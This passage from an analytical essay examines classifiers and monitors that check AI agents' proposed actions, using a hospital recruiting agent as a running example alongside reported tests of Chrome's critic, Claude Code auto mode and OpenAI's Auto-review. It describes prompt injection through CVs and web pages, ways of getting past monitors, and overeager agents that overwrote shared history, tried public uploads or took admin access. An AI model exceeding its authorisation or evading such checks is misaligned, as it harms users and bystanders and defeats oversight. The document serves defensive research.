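Alongside the critic, Chrome uses another classifier to scan pages for injections and a separate gate to restrict the agent to websites relevant to the task. The agent is also meant to get the user's permission before it makes a payment or sends a message.

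Parker says that a web page cannot poison the critic directly, but a page's author might still influence the critic through the planner. This could happen if the metadata includes text that the planner wrote, such as the body of a message. Parker does not list what the metadata contains.

Repeated attempts are another possible weakness. Suppose a critic wrongly approves 5% of harmful proposals and a misled planner makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

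1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Real attempts would not be independent, and a critic that can identify the problem might reject them all. Still, the hospital should limit the number of attempts and show a person the rejected proposals along with the final one.

Eight months later, Google still described the critic the same way in *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for business customers (Berschadski, 2026). Berschadski also suggests that recruiters use the browser agent to search public profiles and create candidate files. This resembles the hospital's situation because candidates write their own profiles. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic stops an attack or vetoes a legitimate action, so its use in Chrome shows that the arrangement is practical but not how well it works.

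### The hospital's choice of arrangement

A hospital has told its agent to recruit nurses, take up references and check every appointee against the nursing register before making an offer. The agent has read a nurse's CV and proposes an action. The hospital could get a verdict on the proposal in four ways.

| Arrangement | Untrusted text that reaches the classifier | What the classifier cannot know |
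|---|---|---|
| The agent judges itself | The whole CV, and the agent's reasoning about it | Whether the CV is true, or has already distorted the agent's reasoning |
| A second model reads the CV | The whole CV, and any of it repeated in the proposal | Whether the CV is true |
| A second model reads fixed fields | No free text, but the applicant's claims determine the values | Anything that has no field, and whether the values are right |
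| A second model reads only the action and the employer's instruction | None if software describes the action, otherwise whatever the agent repeats | The applicant's circumstances, wishes and any attempt at manipulation |

Suppose the CV falsely states that the regulator has already confirmed the nurse's registration, and the agent proposes an offer without the check. An agent that judges itself has already accepted the claim once and will probably accept it again. A second model that reads the CV has not already accepted the claim, but is no better able to test it. The result from the model with fixed fields depends on how the hospital designed the form. A field for "registration confirmed" may repeat the false claim, while a field for the registration number lets software look the nurse up. The model that sees only the action and the instruction has the easiest task, because the instruction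 requires a check before any offer and the proposal leaves it out.

The order is almost reversed if the nurse's CV includes a request not to contact her current employer and the agent proposes to ring that employer. The agent and the second model that reads the CV both receive her request. The model with fixed fields receives it only if the form has a place for it. The model that receives only the action and the instruction will probably approve the call, because the hospital asked for references.

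Isolation therefore works best when the employer's rule decides the case regardless of what the applicant says, and worst when the decision depends on what the applicant wants. Chrome's critic and the auto mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both come close to using only the action and the instruction.

### What if the user's goal is unethical?

Chrome's critic checks whether each action serves the user's goal. This kind of check protects the user from outsiders, but it doesn't protect people the user might harm, because it will approve an action that serves a bad goal. If a manager tells the hospital's agent to reject every applicant over 50, rejecting someone because of their age matches the instruction.

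However, isolation only limits what the classifier reads, and the hospital can still choose what to ask it. Yan and colleagues treat the user and the organisation that deploys the agent as separate sources of authority, so they count a request as harmful if its aim falls outside what the organisation permits. The hospital could give its isolated classifier a written policy on fair recruitment that the manager can't edit, and ask whether the action complies with both the policy and the instruction, while still leaving the applicant no way to address the classifier.

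This doesn't help if the organisation's policy is itself unjust. The classifier would then need an independent standard, such as employment law or a general question about moral permissibility. The manager's instruction also comes from an interested party. A manager who wants to exclude older nurses may describe the aim as building a team with long-term potential, and an isolated classifier has to rely on that description.

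### Judging discrimination may require the CV

A classifier that receives only "reject applicant 214" cannot distinguish between an agent rejecting a nurse for lacking a qualification and rejecting a nurse for having red hair. Xiang and colleagues describe the same problem with an earlier defence that replaced outside data with placeholders, which removed information that some tasks required.

Results from Yan and colleagues suggest that context can matter a great deal. They compared eight systems on a benchmark of safe and unsafe tool use, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

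F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Yan and colleagues' own system, PROVISO, scored 99.1%, and a guard that reads the interaction history scored 92.1%. The other six scored between 29% and 65%. They attribute the gap partly to guards judging the call alone, when its safety often depends on the user's request and on what earlier tools returned. But Yan and colleagues had trained PROVISO on examples from the same benchmark, and the other high scorer was the benchmark's own guard, so context can't explain the whole gap. PROVISO also reads outside content, which it marks as such, so it is not isolated. They did not test it against attacks designed to beat it.

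The hospital can judge discrimination in several ways without giving up isolation altogether. Some discrimination is easier to see across many decisions than in one CV. If the agent shortlists 30% of applicants under 50 and 10% of those over 50 with the same qualifications, ordinary software can report the difference, and no single applicant's wording will change it much.

The hospital could also let the classifier read a nurse's CV only when she would not gain from an approval. A nurse who wants to skip the register check benefits if the classifier approves, so it should not read her CV. If the agent proposes to reject a nurse, she has no reason to argue for the rejection, so reading her CV is less dangerous. She might still insert text to make the classifier veto the rejection, so a veto should send the case to a recruiter and never turn the rejection into an offer.

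Another option is to run both kinds of classifier and act only if both approve:

allowed = isolated classifier approves AND reading classifier approves.

Suppose the isolated classifier wrongly allows 8 of 100 harmful actions. Even an applicant who completely controls the reading classifier can't get more than those 8 past both classifiers, as long as the isolated classifier receives the same proposals. The reading classifier may also catch some of the 8. However, using both classifiers gives the hospital more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they block between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

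### The agent can carry the applicant's claims into its proposal

Isolation achieves little if the agent repeats the applicant's claims, for instance by proposing "an offer to a nurse whose registration the regulator has confirmed". An applicant could also influence earlier steps, so that the final proposal follows logically from a false premise. Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers may still mislead a judge in this way after a system has removed the raw text.

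The simplest response is to withhold the agent's explanation from the classifier. Software can build the description of the action from the tool call, for instance "create offer; applicant 214; register check not completed". The register status has to come from the hospital's own records, not from the agent.

Some details of an action have to come from outside sources, so Yan and colleagues suggest that an action is admissible if trusted sources authorise the operation and its target. Its other details may come from outside sources too. In their example, the user wants a bill paid into account B, but a line in the bill redirects the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the bill, but only the user or the organisation can authorise the recipient. For the hospital, a nurse's preferred start date may come from the CV, but a waiver of the register check may not.

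*ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that enforces such limits. For every call, ordinary software checks the tool, its effect and the source of each detail against what the task allows. This is meant to catch attacks that change a sensitive detail in a call to a permitted tool, which a check on the tool alone would miss.

These checks establish where a value came from, not whether it is true, and someone still has to decide which details are sensitive. Xiang and colleagues show how easily a rule can miss one, using a payment policy that requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious web page can inflate the amount and the policy will allow it. The same policy would block a legitimate payment if the recipient's details were on the bill.

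The isolated classifier also gets no signal if another part of the system finds an injection in the CV. Xiang and colleagues doubt that a model should keep relying on a document after detecting malicious instructions in it. The hospital could pass that detection result to the classifier as one more yes-or-no field, without exposing it to the injected text.

### A second copy may share the agent's weaknesses

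In *Same Model, Different Hat*, published by the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) argue that a judge built on the same type of model as the system it checks can fail in the same way. They based this conclusion on judges that read the untrusted text. An isolated judge doesn't receive that text, so the same injection cannot reach both models directly.

A shared weakness can matter even without an injection. If the agent finds a slanted description of the register check convincing and repeats it, a copy of the same model may find it convincing too. Suppose the agent makes an improper proposal in 10% of cases. If the classifier misses 10% of those proposals and its mistakes are independent of the agent's, 1% of all cases end in an improper action (0.1 × 0.1). If the classifier shares every blind spot of the agent, it misses all of those proposals, and 10% of all cases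 end in an improper action.

Separate weights are useful here because a model from another developer may not make the same mistakes. But many developers train on similar data, so the hospital can't assume that two models are independent. It would have to measure how often both approve the same bad proposal. Berschadski and Parker don't report this rate for Chrome, where the planner and the critic both come from Google's Gemini family. A rule in ordinary software, such as a block on any offer without a completed register check, doesn't share the models' weaknesses.

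## What has a deployed action classifier caught and missed?

Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which resembles Chrome's critic. In the first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

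Claude Code runs commands on a user's computer and originally asked permission before most of them. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions.

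### Two layers of defence

A probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. The probe deletes nothing, so a false alarm can't remove a fact the agent needs.

The classifier then judges what the agent proposes to do. Reading a file changes nothing, and a user can review edits inside the project folder afterwards, so both go ahead without a check. Most other commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, which works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and may overrule the block.

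The classifier works from a written policy. Users can edit which systems it trusts, what it blocks and what exceptions it makes, but they can't edit the part that explains how to interpret their wishes. Under that fixed part, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix it.

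### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent is trying to run. Software strips out the tool results and everything the agent wrote in its own words.

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because hostile text enters through them and the classifier rarely needs them. If a web page causes the agent to send passwords to a stranger, sending them is wrong whatever the page contained. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own words so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, such as by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier.

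The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer and the user never mentioned that job's number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. In the hospital, it couldn't determine whether "applicant 214" came from the shortlist or from a mistake.

One of auto mode's rules shows this drawback. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks some deletions if the target's name appeared only in the output of an earlier command. The user can clear the block by naming the target. The agent can also clear it by writing the full name into the command, but the classifier's input still doesn't show why the agent picked that target.

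Withholding the agent's messages and the tool results also improved the classifier's performance on overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user would approve. Anthropic suspects this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

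Since then, Anthropic has used ordinary software to restore some useful context without letting the agent or a web page describe it. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier also reads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists such files among the places where an injection could persist across sessions. If someone other than the user can edit the file, the classifier is less isolated from injections than it appears.

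A similar problem arises when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so the whole task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover, when it can still distinguish the agent's instruction from the user's. The classifier also checks the second agent's actions at the end, but if it flags them, it only adds a warning.

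### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending confidential data to an outsider).

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
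|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning cut the false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also cleared dangerous actions that the quick answer had stopped. Missed exfiltration attempts rose from 18 to 57. Anthropic accepted this trade because frequent interruptions drive users to switch off the checks. A hospital could instead keep the quick block for actions it can't undo and ask a person to review each block.

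The classifier let through about nine of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the quick stage and to choose what the classifier would read, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

A false block usually does little harm, because the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. This limits how many times an agent can try to get past the classifier.

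### Mistaking a sign of consent for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether the user's words covered it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes to a program, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

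These mistakes did not require an attacker. The words came from the user, whom the classifier has good reason to trust, so neither isolating the classifier from documents nor training it to resist injections helps.

The same mistake would be serious in a moral judgement. Consent justifies an act only if the right person gave it, it covers this particular act, and it still stands. A ward manager who writes "we need her here by Monday" has not waived the register check. A nurse who agrees that the hospital may take up references has not agreed to a call to her current employer. Workplace messages contain many remarks like these, so a classifier that looks for signs of approval will nearly always find some.

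Auto mode's classifier also enforces restrictions that users state in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish its changes, the classifier blocks any attempt until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that a condition for publishing has been met. But the restriction exists only as a message in the conversation, so it can be lost when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

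Some of the newer default rules require more specific consent. For instance, the agent may not delete a stored resource it didn't create unless the user has named that resource. Anthropic hasn't reported a new result for the 52 overeager actions, so it isn't clear how much these rules have reduced the error.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of judgement on eight other guards. The study used 50 scenarios, each in four versions with the same action. Two versions contained a valid permission. In the other two, the permission might cover something else, come from the wrong person or no longer be in force. A guard that always approved or always refused would therefore get half the cases wrong.

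Two guards, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got all 160 test cases right. Three others approved between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content rather than whether an action is permitted, approved 72 of the forbidden actions.

The consent error may still be hard to fix despite the perfect scores, because each of these cases came with a written policy and a record of the permission, whereas users of Claude Code make loose requests and leave the classifier to infer what they have allowed. To address the error, the hospital could record every waiver of a check with the name of the person who granted it, the nurse it covers and its expiry date, and give the classifier that record instead of the recruiter's messages.

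Even with a clear record, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests in a set of 1,215 taken from public examples of access-control software. In one case, it stopped a woman from viewing an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed that submitting a claim gives someone the right to view it.

Jing and colleagues also tested requiring two guards to approve each action. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one request. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard's approval as well blocked that request, but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. Requiring approval from both an isolated classifier and one that reads the CV could block just as many permitted requests if one is much less accurate than the other.

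The software blocked some actions in the study only because it could not read the model's answer. When asked to give findings and evidence in a set format, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B failed to give a readable answer in between 117 and 124 of the 160 cases, and the software blocked every one. A tester who counted only blocked actions would have thought the guard very safe.

### Compared with human reviewers

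Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

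| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human reviewer of this kind would have gained almost nothing.

The testers' refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every step, but weaker evidence against human review in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Real users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably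 have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people still read requests that cover a whole task. A recruiter who reviews two proposed exceptions a week is in a much better position to judge them than a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

The experiment probably provides little evidence about the consent error, because its commands were clearly dangerous, while the error arises when the user has asked for something close to the dangerous action.

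Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

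All three catches that Anthropic describes from its own offices involved an overeager agent and no attacker. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to put the report on a public website instead. In another, the agent was about to shut down processes on a large shared system, which would have destroyed other people's work in progress. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

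Anthropic's argument from the block rate at Gusto, a software company, is weaker because false alarms alone could produce that rate. About 10% of Gusto sessions contain at least one block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the March false positive rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a false block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

### Tests with deliberate attacks

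Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then ran the old and new versions on attacks Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

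Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The rate for unfamiliar attacks may be slightly higher, since the total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the unshared set also started at 12%, its miss rate after the change would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%.

Apollo's comparison used the same attacks before and after the classifier's improvement, so it doesn't show how the improved classifier would do against attacks designed to beat it.

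Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft, and ran each one ten times on every model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | No reviewer | With automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
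| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero for auto mode is weak evidence about the classifier because it mainly reflects how well the agents themselves resisted. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, successes fell from 137 to 42, which is better evidence that a separate reviewer can help.

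Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The attacks were new to all the models compared, but nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. Optimising them against a Claude model might also have favoured OpenAI's agent, yet its rate was still higher. By the time Anthropic published, OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer, which could score differently.

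### What zero successes can rule out

Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 720, this gives an upper 95% bound of about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again, so the runs are not fully independent. Counting only the 72 different scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how much the outcome varies from run to run.

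An operator should plan for the higher number, because a new attack is more like a new scenario than a repeat of an old one. Testing three models adds little evidence about new scenarios, since all three faced the same 72.

Neither bound covers an attacker who learns from failures. Anthropic reports that, on another prompt injection test, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

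### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where ordinary software blocks access to the network and most of the computer's files. When an action would go outside the sandbox, Auto-review, a separate agent, decides whether to allow it by considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage.

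In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of harmful actions that resulted from prompt injection, counting only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses were too minor to block.

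These results don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode at judging overeager actions. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions in which a user's vague request often made the action look authorised.

OpenAI's 99.3% and Trajectory Labs' 5.83% measure different things. OpenAI counted how often the reviewer refused a harmful action it was shown, whereas Trajectory Labs counted how often an attack reached its goal by any route. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer only evaluates requests to cross a boundary, so an attack might succeed without ever reaching it. The two tests also used different attacks.

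Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that the reviewer approved some commands it should have refused. They don't expect systems of this type ever to provide firm guarantees.

### The case for fixed limits

Willison (2026) was sceptical from the start, objecting in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that any protection based on AI is non-deterministic, so nobody can be sure it will make the same decision every time. Willison wants agents to run in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

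The August results changed part of that view. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve each action. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

Later that month, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts in small tests, and Anthropic told him its classifier was a best-effort measure, not a security guarantee. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, concludes that a sandbox is the only safe choice when someone might attack the agent. He later accepted that the attack was not prompt injection in the usual sense, so it does not directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result.

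Anthropic agrees with much of this. In *How we contain Claude across products*, it accepts that every probabilistic defence misses something and argues for hard limits on what an agent can reach. It describes an internal exercise in February 2026, before auto mode's release, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing a harmful request. The agent carried out the request in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a check on the user's intentions would have found nothing unusual.

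The hospital could have the same problem if a recruiter copies a nurse's e-mail into the agent's instructions. An isolated classifier would then receive the nurse's words as though the recruiter had written them.

Anthropic and Willison still disagree about what a classifier can do without a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation lists a sandbox as an optional addition to auto mode, whereas Willison regards it as the main protection. Willison's position is safer for a company whose agent reads documents from people who could gain by manipulating it, because auto mode's strongest results come from accidents and from attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

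### Authorised and harmless does not mean right

Auto mode's classifier judges whether the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside systems without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The last group comes closest to ethics because it protects people who never dealt with the agent, but no rule covers whether the user's purpose is fair.

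If a manager asked Claude Code for a program that ranks job applicants by age, most of the work would be edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Auto-review also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them.

Coding also suits an isolated classifier unusually well. Anthropic could remove the tool results and get better verdicts because a command to delete a folder or send a file to a website contains most of the information needed to judge it. The same design might perform much worse on a proposal to reject a job applicant, because the proposal alone contains less of that information.

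An ethics classifier's error rate would also be harder to measure, because that requires a set of cases with agreed answers. The three experts who labelled the scenarios for Jing and colleagues agreed on 186 of 200, but people often disagree far more about moral cases. A hospital could measure how often an ethics classifier misses a skipped register check. For a disputed exception on compassionate grounds, the hospital would first have to decide whose judgement counts as correct.
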